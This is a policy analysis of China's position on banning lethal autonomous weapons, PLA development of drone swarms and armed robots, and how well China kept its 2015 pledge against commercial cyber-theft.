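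The legal half of this argument is nearly conclusive if the ban covers only use. A ban on developing the weapons could add something to existing law, but China ruled out such a ban in 2018. In 2022 it proposed an instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems" without repeating the limit to use, but its model was still the blinding-laser protocol, which bans use and transfer but permits development. The proposal therefore seems to extend existing law, at most, by banning the transfer of these weapons, which nobody is known to have.

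The claim about what armies want is less certain. A commander who expects the enemy to jam every signal might accept a weapon with no link to its operators. A government might want a weapon it cannot stop as a deterrent, because a threat to retaliate is more credible if nobody can call it off. But both would want the weapon to hit the enemy and spare their own side, and a weapon that can do so does not meet the fourth condition, that it kills regardless of its targets. That condition is therefore the main reason the ban would cover almost nothing armies want.

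The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which China's defenders can cite, is a good argument for acting early but a poor one for the five conditions. It banned a weapon before anyone had used it. Early bans are easier to accept because no army has to give up equipment it relies on, and they may stop an industry from forming. But the protocol identifies the banned lasers by essentially one feature, which is that they are designed to blind people permanently. Such a laser could be effective in battle, and a soldier could aim it at one opponent, so the protocol took a real option away from armies. A ban on only those lasers that fire at everyone in sight and have no off switch would have protected very few people.

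Another defence is that the narrow text is an opening bid. Diplomats often start with the version the fewest states will oppose and widen it later, and any first protocol would establish that states can outlaw a form of autonomy. China's phrase "include but not limited to" and its request for more specific criteria mean it could still accept a broader text.

An opening bid should change over time, though, and China's list of conditions stayed the same from 2018 to 2025. Formal negotiations never began, and few governments make concessions before bargaining starts. But China was among the states that wanted to wait, so it can hardly use the delay as an excuse for long. When talks do begin, it will matter which conditions China gives up, because some concessions would have little practical effect. Dropping evolution alone would leave the swarm legal, while dropping indiscriminate killing as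 well would extend the ban to the swarm and to weapons that an army might actually want.

### Votes and summits

The CCW works by consensus, which obscures what individual states want, but the General Assembly votes and the UN publishes the results. Austria has led a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. China abstained in 2023. In 2024, 161 states voted for the resolution in committee, 3 voted against and 13 abstained, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Those totals do not show how China voted.

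In the United Nations roll call for 6 November 2025, China is one of eight states that abstained, and the United States and Russia are among the five that voted against. Delegates also voted separately on eleven paragraphs, and China abstained on all of them, including five that no state opposed.

The resolution made modest demands. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), it called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements that the LAWS expert group was already drafting, "with a view to future negotiation". The campaign was disappointed that the sponsors had not asked for more. About a week earlier, China had published a statement welcoming the expert group's progress and supporting an eventual instrument, so it agreed with much of the resolution's content.

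China abstained on every vote, so its position cannot be explained by an objection to a single paragraph. It may have objected to the General Assembly taking up the subject, because it considers the CCW the most appropriate forum. It may also have wanted to avoid endorsing the sponsors' view that the matter is urgent. Abstaining let China avoid siding with the open opponents without adding to the pressure for talks.

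The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The UN's catalogue entry for it, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), lists China and Russia as additional sponsors. Russia had voted against the draft less than four weeks earlier, so the listing is probably a clerical error and poor evidence that China changed its position.

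How China voted in October 2026 is not established, so the vote cannot yet show whether China has changed its position. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives only the number in favour. That is seven more than in the 2025 committee vote, but the difference could easily come from attendance. In 2025 the number rose by eight between the committee and the full Assembly, where more delegations took part. The increase is therefore not evidence either way about whether China switched sides.

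China has also become less willing to endorse the non-binding texts from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). It joined the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. It declined to endorse a more detailed blueprint at the second, in Seoul in September 2024, and did not endorse the declaration at the third, in Spain in February 2026.

China probably did not object to human control itself in Seoul. The blueprint called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and two months later Xi agreed on nearly the same principle with Biden. China may prefer to make such commitments directly to Washington or through the UN rather than at summits that American allies organize. Sceptics would answer that it endorsed a general text and withdrew when the next one was more specific. Three summits are too few to decide between these explanations.

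### The wider characterisation of September 2026

The LAWS expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Any party could have blocked the report, so China at least let it pass. Paragraph 25 contains the group's "working characterisation" of LAWS, a description of the weapons under discussion. Shortly before the adoption, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how the group understood that paragraph. His explanation is in a machine-generated United Nations transcript.

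Because the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, a system counts if it can do what is described, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. The group considered wording based on purpose or primary function but did not adopt it. According to the chair, officers who pick out a particular enemy formation have determined a "specific group of targets" themselves, but if they give the weapon only a category, and the weapon determines which objects within it to identify, select and engage, the system stays within the characterisation.

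The chair's characterisation gives very different results from China's test for the three imaginary weapons. The swarm clearly falls within it, because it chooses its own targets from among armoured vehicles. The loitering munition and the learning robot probably do too, since an abort link or an off switch does not remove their ability to find and attack a target by themselves. The chair did not mention any requirement that a weapon be indiscriminate, unstoppable or able to evolve.

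China has therefore gone along with a wider description of LAWS than its own, but it has not accepted a wider ban. It had already separated the description from the ban in 2022, when it used the five characteristics to decide which weapons to prohibit and said this would not hamper discussion of how to define LAWS. A Chinese diplomat can agree that the swarm is a LAWS and still call it acceptable. The report makes this position easy to hold, since it leaves open whether any instrument will be binding and, as Türkiye's delegate pointed out, the characterisation by its own terms does not prejudge future understandings.

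Türkiye attached a long list of reservations, including one stating that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard. China stated none when it spoke at a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the transcript of that meeting, published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, China welcomed the report and hoped that the coming conference would agree on "a mutually acceptable mandate" for the next stage. China may have stated reservations on another occasion, and it has little need for them while the characterisation is only provisional.

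In 2016 China rejected "human judgement" as too vague to substitute for a strict definition of the human role. Ten years later it allowed a report that requires control and human judgement so that armies comply with the law. In March, Mako had predicted this sort of concession on terminology.

It is uncertain how much China influenced the text. UNODA lists no Chinese working paper among the group's documents for 2026, and Automated Decision Research does not name China among the delegations that spoke five times or more at the March session. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, but it did not name those delegations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account of the later conference, attributes the weakening to those two countries. China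 may have been content with the text, or it may have let others object.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The September report gave states an agreed working characterisation, which removed one of China's reasons for waiting, but they still disagreed about China's other condition, the scope of regulation. According to Automated Decision Research, 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's parties (a majority), had by then told the expert group or the CCW's parties that the draft elements were a good enough basis for negotiations. Austria wanted the review conference in November to open those negotiations. China was more cautious at the preparatory meeting, where it wanted a mandate that everyone could accept but did not specify that the mandate should be to negotiate a treaty.

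There is little evidence of what China did at the conference, and it is second-hand. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarizes a Guardian report that lists China among the states expressing "support or willingness" for a new protocol. If this is right, China went beyond its position of October 2025, when it was still waiting for conditions to mature.

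However, the category is loose. It also includes "European and NATO states", although the same summary lists Britain, France, Germany and Turkey among the countries that resisted a binding law and argued for a non-binding agreement. Some governments were apparently willing to discuss a protocol but reluctant to be bound by one, and China could have been among them. It is also unclear from the summary whether China wanted the protocol to include its five conditions.

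Accounts of the breakdown focus on countries other than China, and Løvold's does not mention China. In Løvold's account, a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the proposal had become one for a "framework protocol". Overnight its supporters retreated to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, and at around two in the morning to an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the prohibitions. By half past three the parties had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed "including prohibitions and restrictions". Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also holds Russia responsible for blocking formal negotiations.

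The outcome suited China's stated preferences well. The LAWS expert group would keep working by consensus inside the CCW, leaving the question of legal force for later. China had asked for a mandate that all could accept and had set no deadline for a treaty. But the outcome would have suited China just as well if it wanted no treaty, since Russia took the blame.

According to Bot Mutiny, the American delegation told the conference that in meetings that week Xi and Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. The United States remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

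The drafting in 2027 and 2028 should reveal more, because China will have to take a position on specific prohibitions. It could propose to ban only weapons that meet all five conditions, in which case the swarm would count as a LAWS but remain legal. Or it could accept a ban on any autonomous weapon that humans cannot stop, even one that picks its targets carefully. That would make the promise in its 2022 paper, that humans can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, an obligation other states could hold it to.

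## What autonomy China's armed forces are building and testing

While Chinese diplomats discussed definitions in Geneva, the PLA was automating more of the work of finding and attacking targets. Outsiders know about this mainly from the weapons China chooses to show and the PLA's published procurement documents. Both kinds of evidence tend to be weakest on who selects the target and whether anyone can call off the attack, the two facts that matter most to the weapons talks.

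### What "intelligentized" warfare means

PLA writers divide military modernization into three stages. Mechanization supplies modern ships, tanks and aircraft, informatization connects them through networks, and intelligentization adds AI, robots and automated data analysis. Singleton, Burnham and colleagues (2026) note in *China's War Wolves* that in 2022 Xi ordered faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". They write for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which wants tighter curbs on China's robotics industry.

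The PLA wants AI mainly for speed. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) cites the Pentagon's assessment that China would probably try to paralyse an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command posts, and that the PLA wants AI to help find such weak points. The PLA's "intelligentization" also includes translation software, training simulators and weather forecasts, so a speech in favour of it is not evidence of an autonomous weapon.

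Singleton and colleagues sum up current PLA thinking on the human role with a phrase from a 2025 article in a Chinese military journal, "human-set intent, machine-executed operations". Commanders set objectives and limits, and machines carry out the tasks and reassign units as the fighting changes. The article's title is about foreign militaries, so the phrase may not reflect the PLA's own views. It also leaves unclear how much the machines may decide. An officer who orders a swarm to destroy a command vehicle has set the intent, but the software may still decide which vehicle that is. Singleton and colleagues found little open discussion in China of how officers would keep control of fast machines when communications are poor.

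The PLA has defined such weapons much more broadly than China's diplomats do. Kania quotes its dictionary of military terms, which in 2011 described an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Such a weapon need not be indiscriminate or impossible to stop. The two definitions are compatible, since the dictionary describes a type of equipment and the diplomats describe what states should outlaw. But the PLA evidently regards a weapon that picks out targets by itself as normal equipment for an army.

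### What the purchasing records show

Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected these from a larger set using keyword searches and a language model, then read many by hand. The PLA sought AI for targeting on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, locating and tracking targets, the steps before anyone decides to fire. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles.

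The study is good evidence of what the PLA wants, but much weaker evidence of what it has. It covers no classified documents and found no requests for major weapons. Many of the projects were small and had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Probasco and colleagues also left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, which would be the most informative about LAWS, for later research. The documents are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check the findings.

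*China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), an essay based on the same line of research, says more definitely that the PLA is developing drone swarms that can identify and track an adversary and coordinate attacks. It also warns that Chinese state media may exaggerate what new weapons can do.

A request may never lead to a contract, so CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* looked at 2,857 notices of contracts awarded in the same two years. Eleven of the fifteen organisations that won the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. The leading companies included China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes drone swarms, and Norinco, which makes armed robots. Their record of winning contracts makes their demonstrations worth more attention than a start-up's promotional material.

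In October 2025, Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, a wider but less systematic sample. Two dozen tenders and patents described drones that would recognize and track targets and work in formation with little human intervention. In one patent, Beihang University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to improve a swarm's decisions against "low, slow, small" threats, meaning drones and light aircraft. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed. A patent may also cover only the ability to fly in formation without human help, which is different from the ability to attack without human permission.

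### Drone swarms

Kania reports that on 13 April 2018, the day China called for an autonomous weapons ban, the Chinese air force publicized a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms and explore new ways of fighting with them.

This coincidence is weak evidence of bad faith. China wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, so its air force could have held a swarm contest every year without breaking the ban. Nothing suggests that anyone coordinated the two announcements, and a government trying to impress campaigners would probably not have chosen that date for the second. The contest does show that by 2018 the air force wanted swarms that could operate without a pilot for each drone.

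Progress since then has been steady but not especially quick. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025) reviews Chinese military and technical writing for the American research organization CNA. A Chinese university report from 2020 described tests in which CETC launched drones from a helicopter and from a truck that could release 48 of them. In May 2021, state television reported that CETC had tested a launcher for up to 200 drones. Wang Mingliang, an air force senior colonel, called it an important step towards a "true swarm", so he presumably thought the PLA did not have one yet. Ditter concludes that the PLA is developing swarms for a possible invasion or blockade of Taiwan.

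Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) reports that in January 2026 state television showed a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology in which one soldier could control more than 200 drones. A researcher at the university said the drones cooperate through "autonomous negotiation". According to 3dtested's *China reveals 200 strong drone swarm*, they can keep cooperating after losing contact with their operator.

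That last claim bears on whether anyone can stop the swarm. If an enemy jams the signal and the drones attack anyway, the operator cannot call them off. But drones that keep cooperating might also fly home together, or finish only an attack that the operator had already approved. The claim does not specify which of these the engineers chose.

The most revealing demonstration came in March 2026, when state television showed CETC's Atlas system working from launch to strike. In CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), engineers placed three similar-looking targets on a test range, the system identified one as the command vehicle, and a drone hit it. An engineer told viewers that the swarm had "autonomously identified" the vehicle and would next carry out "an autonomous strike".

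People presumably told Atlas to look for a command vehicle, and the software then identified it among the three vehicles. The broadcast doesn't mention anyone approving the strike or any way to abort it, though an editor could have cut either from the 79-second film. The demonstration was much easier than a battle because it took place on a range with three targets and no civilians.

One operator can manage up to 96 Atlas drones, which raises doubts about how closely that person could supervise a large attack. Each truck launches a drone every three seconds, so it can release its full load of 48 in under two and a half minutes. If all 96 drones from two trucks carried warheads and had separate targets, an operator who spent ten seconds on each target would need 16 minutes to approve them all. Human control therefore depends partly on the mission, since approving a single strike by the whole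 swarm on one vehicle would be easy.

Atlas is probably between testing and service. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang 2026) reports that CETC said in September China was speeding up its move from small demonstrations to systematic deployment. CETC has an interest in saying so, although it also cautioned that hundreds of drones flying together can look impressive without being effective in combat. Other work is at an earlier stage. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarizes an article in The Diplomat about PLA-linked research on lethal swarms for urban combat that would strike with minimal human oversight.

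### Armed robots and their export

China's "robot wolves" are four-legged machines about the size of a large dog, and some carry rifles or rocket launchers. Singleton and colleagues describe exercise footage in which they move ahead of infantry through mock towns and onto beaches. According to Chinese accounts, the robots can detect and track targets and prepare to engage them within about 150 metres of an enemy position.

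*China's robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026), a China Daily article republished by Asia News Network, reports the builders' claim that Norinco's robots lock on to a target, send the information to their human controllers and wait for permission to fire. eWeek's *China Unveils Rifle-Armed Robot Dog 'Wolf Packs' for AI Warfare* quotes a similar statement from the South China Morning Post. The two accounts agree on the human role, unlike accounts of the swarms, but both rest on Chinese claims that outsiders have not tested.

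A drill shows that some troops train with a weapon, but not how many units own one or would use it in war. Some writers conclude too much from the exercises. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, for example, treats an assault drill in October 2025 as confirmation that the robots are now standard in both of China's main theatres.

The PLA could also drop the requirement for permission to fire without any visible change to the robot. Giving permission depends on a working radio link, and PLA planners expect to fight in cities where buildings and jamming interrupt communications. A robot that needs permission cannot fire when the link is down, so commanders would have a practical reason to relax the rule.

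Norinco is promoting the robots abroad, including a strike model called Yuxue that can carry automatic rifles, grenade launchers and small missiles. Its marketing emphasizes that the robot can map its surroundings, plan a route and avoid obstacles by itself, but does not claim that it can fire by itself. The China Daily article names no buyer, so it shows that Norinco is offering the robots for sale but not that it has sold any. Chinese companies also exhibited arms at the World Defense Show and the Singapore Airshow in 2026, and Asia Society's newsletter covers new long-range drones.

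China's statements about human control offer little protection once a weapon leaves the country. A foreign army would decide who gives permission to fire, and it might pay an engineer to remove the need for permission. Even if the ban China proposes covered transfers, it would not apply to a robot designed to wait for a human's permission.

### Uncrewed aircraft and attack drones

China's larger combat drones are further along as aircraft, but there is less information about how they choose targets. Newdick (2026) reports in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* that in November 2026 Beijing publicized the GJ-11 stealth drone's first live-fire strike and its flights alongside crewed J-16 and J-20 fighters. A related drone, the GJ-21, then completed its first catapult launches and arrested landings aboard the assault ship Sichuan, according to Wolf (2026) in *China’s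 GJ-21 stealth combat drone completes its first catapult launches*.

Landing on a ship without a pilot takes considerable automation, but it doesn't involve selecting a target. The strike is not much more informative, because an officer on the ground or in a nearby fighter could have chosen the target and released the weapon, or software could have done some of that work.

Small attack drones range from fully piloted to highly automatic. At a PLA exercise in July 2025, hidden operators used drones' cameras to fly them into mock targets, according to DefenseMirror's *China Reveals Robot Wolves*. This is the least autonomous kind of loitering munition, since a person steers it to the end. Singleton and colleagues report that a Norinco spokesperson has described a more automatic tactic, in which cheap drones would provoke an enemy's air defences into switching on their radars and other drones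 would home in on the signals. People would choose the area and the type of signal, and the drone would attack whichever radar it detected.

The table shows what is known about the human role in each system. "Unclear" means the evidence above does not settle the point.

| System | Who selects the target | Can a human stop the attack? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas swarm | Software picked one vehicle from three, and people presumably set the type | Unclear | Tested, with deployment promised by its maker |
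| Defence university's 200-drone swarm | Unclear | Unclear, especially after contact is lost | Tested |
| Robot wolves | Software locks on and a human permits firing | Yes, before firing, according to Norinco | Used in exercises and offered for export |
| GJ-11 stealth drone | Unclear | Unclear | Flown by the air force, with a live strike publicized |
| Piloted attack drones | The operator | Yes, while the link works | Used in exercises |
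| Radar-homing drones | The drone, among radars that switch on | Unclear | Described as a tactic |

### The duty to review new weapons

China already has a legal duty to examine these weapons, with or without a LAWS treaty. It is a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would violate international law in some or all circumstances. Because the duty begins with study and development, it covers prototypes as well as weapons in service.

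A careful reviewer of Atlas would ask how often the software mistakes an ambulance for a command vehicle, what the drones do when someone jams them, and whether the operator has time to object. Depending on the answers, the swarm might be lawful against ships on the open sea but unlawful in a city.

China reveals so little about its reviews that outsiders must rely on limited oversight by bodies such as the International Committee of the Red Cross and UN fact-finding missions, as Mako notes for the Lieber Institute. Article 36 does not require a state to publish its findings, so secrecy is not a violation, but it prevents outsiders from knowing whether PLA lawyers approved Atlas, restricted it or never saw it.

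There is some reason to doubt the quality of any legal reviews. Chinese defence experts worry that the PLA's standards and its testing and evaluation are not robust enough, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. Lawyers reviewing a weapon can't know its error rate unless someone has measured it. This evidence is indirect, because the experts were discussing whether AI would work in war, not whether it would be legal.

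### Why Chinese officers want humans in control

Many of the Chinese experts in the CSET study have misgivings about using untrustworthy AI in military systems, largely for practical reasons. A weapon that misreads its surroundings may waste an attack or hit friendly troops, and the PLA lacks recent combat experience from which to learn how its machines would fail.

Kania argued in 2018 that the Communist Party's insistence on tight control of the army is a further reason for caution. But Kania also thought the PLA had little objection to letting a human supervise a weapon, with the ability to intervene, instead of approving each attack. Atlas, which has one operator for up to 96 drones, is consistent with that view.

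In November 2026, writers in the PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, argued that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command, citing Ukraine's battlefield information system, Delta. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) also reports that American analysts doubt the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves.

Distrust of officers can also favor automation. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul write that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command, and that the PLA may be tempted to use AI advice instead of relying on inexperienced commanders. A machine that does exactly what headquarters programmed might seem safer to the party than an officer who improvises. Because the party wants control, it will probably avoid unpredictable weapons, but it may not require a soldier to approve every strike. Concerns about reliability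 may also fade as the technology improves.

### Whether any system breaks a promise

No known Chinese system breaches a commitment that China has clearly made. The ban China supports is not in force, and it never promised to stop developing autonomous weapons in the meantime.

China's broader statements are harder to apply. Reuters notes that Chinese defence leaders have publicly committed to keeping weapons under human control. The robot wolves meet that commitment if they work as Norinco says. Atlas might also meet it if launching and watching the swarm counts as control, but an "autonomous strike" would be hard to reconcile with a requirement that a human approve each target.

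The university's swarm is the most likely to conflict with China's stated position. In 2022 China proposed that an autonomous weapon should be acceptable only if humans can suspend it at any time. If the 200 drones would continue an attack after losing their operator's signal, the PLA is developing a weapon that fails that standard. This would contradict China's policy but not violate the law, because the standard was only proposed. The evidence cannot show whether the drones would do this, or whether China has met its binding duty to review them.

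### Whether the proposed ban would cover any of them

As far as outsiders can tell, China's proposed ban would cover none of these weapons, because each seems not to meet at least one of the ban's five conditions. The robot wolves are exempt because a human approves each attack, and the piloted drones because a human flies them. The radar-homing drones are built to strike a particular kind of target rather than to kill indiscriminately, and there is no sign that the GJ-11 kills indiscriminately either.

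Atlas is exempt because it can tell targets apart, an ability its makers advertise. It distinguished a command vehicle from two lookalikes, so it does not kill indiscriminately in China's sense. The university's swarm probably fails to meet another condition too, because nothing suggests that it keeps learning in battle in ways its developers did not expect. They trained the algorithm in simulators and on live flights, according to DroneXL (2026). Secret programmes might include something more extreme that neither parades nor public tenders would reveal.

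In television footage, Atlas appeared to identify its target on its own, so the LAWS expert group's wider characterisation of September 2026 probably covers it. China has already shown the weapon publicly and may have to argue that it is legal when the group drafts prohibitions in 2027 and 2028.

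## The 2015 promise not to hack for commercial gain

China's promise to the United States in September 2015 is the nearest thing to an experiment in either record. Both governments published the wording, the promise applied from a known date, and security companies had been counting Chinese intrusions for years. But at about the same time, Xi was reorganizing the PLA and punishing corruption, and Washington was threatening sanctions, so a fall in hacking could have had several causes.

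### How the promise came about

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant traced years of theft from businesses to a PLA unit. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, which had by then bought Mandiant, recounts how such reports helped the US government confront China until Edward Snowden's leaks shifted attention to American surveillance.

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five PLA officers with hacking six American organisations in the nuclear, metals and solar industries. The attorney general called these the first charges against a state actor for this type of hacking (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015, *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*). In April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the American property of anyone who stole trade secrets by hacking. By August, officials were reportedly preparing sanctions against Chinese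 companies that had profited from stolen designs (Burke, 2021, *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*).

Shortly before Xi visited in late September, Chinese police reportedly arrested a handful of hackers at Washington's request. In a speech in Seattle, Xi said that "the Chinese government will not, in whatever form, engage in commercial theft". Three days later, he and Obama announced their understanding.

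### What the words cover

According to the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), the United States and China agreed that neither of them "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", which here covers companies' trade secrets and other confidential data. The promise applies only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Goldsmith and Williams (2017), in *The Chinese Hacking Indictments and the Frail "Norm" Against Commercial Espionage*, note that the commitment also appears in China's own summary of the visit and is not legally binding.

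"Conduct" covers the PLA and the Ministry of State Security, while "knowingly support" covers contractors, criminals and anyone else officials might pay or protect. An official who hires a contractor without asking who else it steals from can deny knowing about those thefts. Xi raised a version of this problem in private. In the White House transcript *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama recalls Xi telling him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people. Obama replied that he could not vouch for every American either.

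The term "cyber-enabled theft" does not cover a spy who bribes an engineer to carry files out of the building, though Xi's wording in Seattle would have.

The term "intellectual property" is broad enough to cover price lists and negotiating positions as well as designs, but it does not obviously cover personal records. *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2018) counts the hack of the hotel company Marriott among the thefts that continued after the promise. The hackers took guests' personal records, including millions of passport numbers. The theft was serious and useful to an intelligence service, but the records were not trade secrets.

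The last phrase, about intent, is the most important limit because it makes the same theft permissible or forbidden depending on who was meant to benefit. The terms allow Chinese hackers to copy a radar design for the PLA, but not to help a Chinese manufacturer undercut the American one. Burke observes that both leaders tacitly accepted hacking for national security, and that neither explained where it ended and hacking for commercial gain began.

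Washington wanted this exemption for itself. The Diplomat's *China-US Cyber Agreements* points out that American policy openly includes collecting intelligence on foreign science and technology, including companies' design secrets, to counter other countries' advances. A promise not to spy on foreign companies at all would have restricted American agencies too.

Xi's spoken promise was broader than the written one. According to the interpreter at the news conference, he said that neither government would "engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual properties", and he did not mention intent. By that standard, China has committed many more violations. The written text is the fairer standard because both governments agreed to it, but American officials who accuse China of breaking its word can cite Xi's statement.

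### The copies

Two months later, G20 leaders adopted nearly the same sentence at their summit in Antalya. Burke quotes it as affirming that "no country should conduct or support" such theft. The G20 dropped "knowingly", which closes one loophole, but it kept the phrase about intent and weakened the commitment by replacing "will" with "should".

China also made similar promises to Britain in 2015 and to Australia in April 2017, and issued a bilateral declaration with Germany. These agreements made the norm look more general and gave more governments standing to complain. Britain later complained, as did Australian researchers.

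### Counting intrusions before and after

FireEye published the best-known count in June 2016. Its analysts reviewed activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that they suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. Their data came from investigating break-ins and monitoring customers' networks. They counted a compromise whenever a group remotely entered a victim's network, and found 262, of which 182 were in the United States and 80 were in 25 other countries.

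Goldsmith (2016), in *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, reads FireEye's chart as showing that active compromises fell from between 60 and 70 a month in 2014 to fewer than ten from the autumn of 2015. The 262 compromises over forty months average fewer than seven new ones a month, so the chart must count each intrusion in every month it lasted. It therefore shows how many networks the groups were inside at one time, and is a weaker guide to how often they broke into new ones.

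Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90% fall in Chinese hacking over two years and said China appeared to be keeping its promise. FireEye's data don't fully support that conclusion, because the company counted intrusions of every kind, including the political and military spying that the promise allows. Commercial theft could have continued unchanged despite the 90% fall. FireEye also saw only its own customers and the cases it investigated. But it had no business reason to report a decline. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reports that the company cut its 2016 revenue forecast by more than $60 million as incidents became smaller and quicker to clean up.

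Thirteen of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. FireEye describes ten sets of intrusions, against targets that included chipmakers, an aerospace company and a healthcare organisation. It did not report seeing a company's technical files leave the network after the promise in any of the ten, although one group had bundled up data on navigation software and another had prepared files on technology used in American military projects. Laura Galante, FireEye's director of threat intelligence, told Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that intruders were still getting in but that FireEye was not seeing data theft "at such a volume as before". She added that it was hard to know whether the intruders had state sponsors or economic motives.

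The US government's first public assessments agreed that hacking had fallen. In July 2018 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) described continuing Chinese activity "at lower volumes" than before the promise, without giving figures. Most detected operations against private industry targeted defence contractors, or technology and communications firms that serve governments and businesses. The center defines economic espionage as the theft of any trade secret, whoever benefits, so the promise did not cover some of the activity it describes. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* warned that a news story had misleadingly presented the document as evidence of a growing threat. Also in July 2018, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington said of the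 agreement that "most people think it's holding" (Mitchell, 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*).

By November the official view had changed, and the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) claimed that theft was becoming more frequent. USTR's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) relies on security companies for much of its evidence. CrowdStrike saw Chinese state hacking speed up, FireEye saw dormant groups return, and Carbon Black found that 68% of the incident responders it surveyed blamed China for more attacks than any other country. The survey measured opinion, and none of these findings is a count that can be compared with FireEye's from 2016. USTR was also defending tariffs it had already imposed. But Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency with access to classified evidence, also described a resurgence over the previous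 year. Hacking probably increased in 2018, though it is unclear by how much or whether it returned to its 2014 level.

### Why the intrusions fell

The promise cannot have started the decline, which FireEye dates from the middle of 2014, more than a year earlier. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, before Xi's visit. FireEye suspected that someone may have ordered a pause to spare Xi bad publicity. Such a pause should have ended when he flew home, yet the monthly count was still below ten the following spring. The promise is one possible reason it stayed low.

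Public exposure and the fear of penalties fit the dates better. The decline began around the time of the charges against the five officers, and Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and later ran FireEye, credited it to those charges and the embarrassment caused by his company's 2013 report. The threat of sanctions grew during the summer of 2015, when the count fell fastest. One group in FireEye's study breached several American victims through 2014, then apparently stopped attacking organisations in the United States while it continued to break into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. American pressure would explain that pattern better than a purge or reorganisation in Beijing, which would have given the group no obvious reason to spare only American targets. However, this is a single group, and it stopped before the promise.

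The PLA's reorganization came too late to have started the fall, but it may explain why the count stayed low. Xi created the Strategic Support Force, which took over the PLA's cyber units, on 31 December 2015, when the count was already low. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018) that the PLA's hackers had in effect received orders to support military goals and leave industrial espionage alone.

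Segal also thinks the anti-corruption campaign mattered, because many hackers were using tools they had built on duty to steal for private clients after work. Goldsmith combines this explanation with American pressure. In his account, Xi learned from the charges and public reports what some of his officers were doing, and stopped them because unauthorized theft threatened his control. John Carlin, the Justice Department official who oversaw the 2014 charges, had suggested that not everyone in the Chinese government knew about the hacking before Washington exposed it. If Goldsmith is right, the United States helped Xi do something he already wanted to do, and the fall in hacking is weak evidence of whether China will accept limits it dislikes. The explanation is plausible, but FireEye's data cannot distinguish a soldier's private thefts from those a commander ordered.

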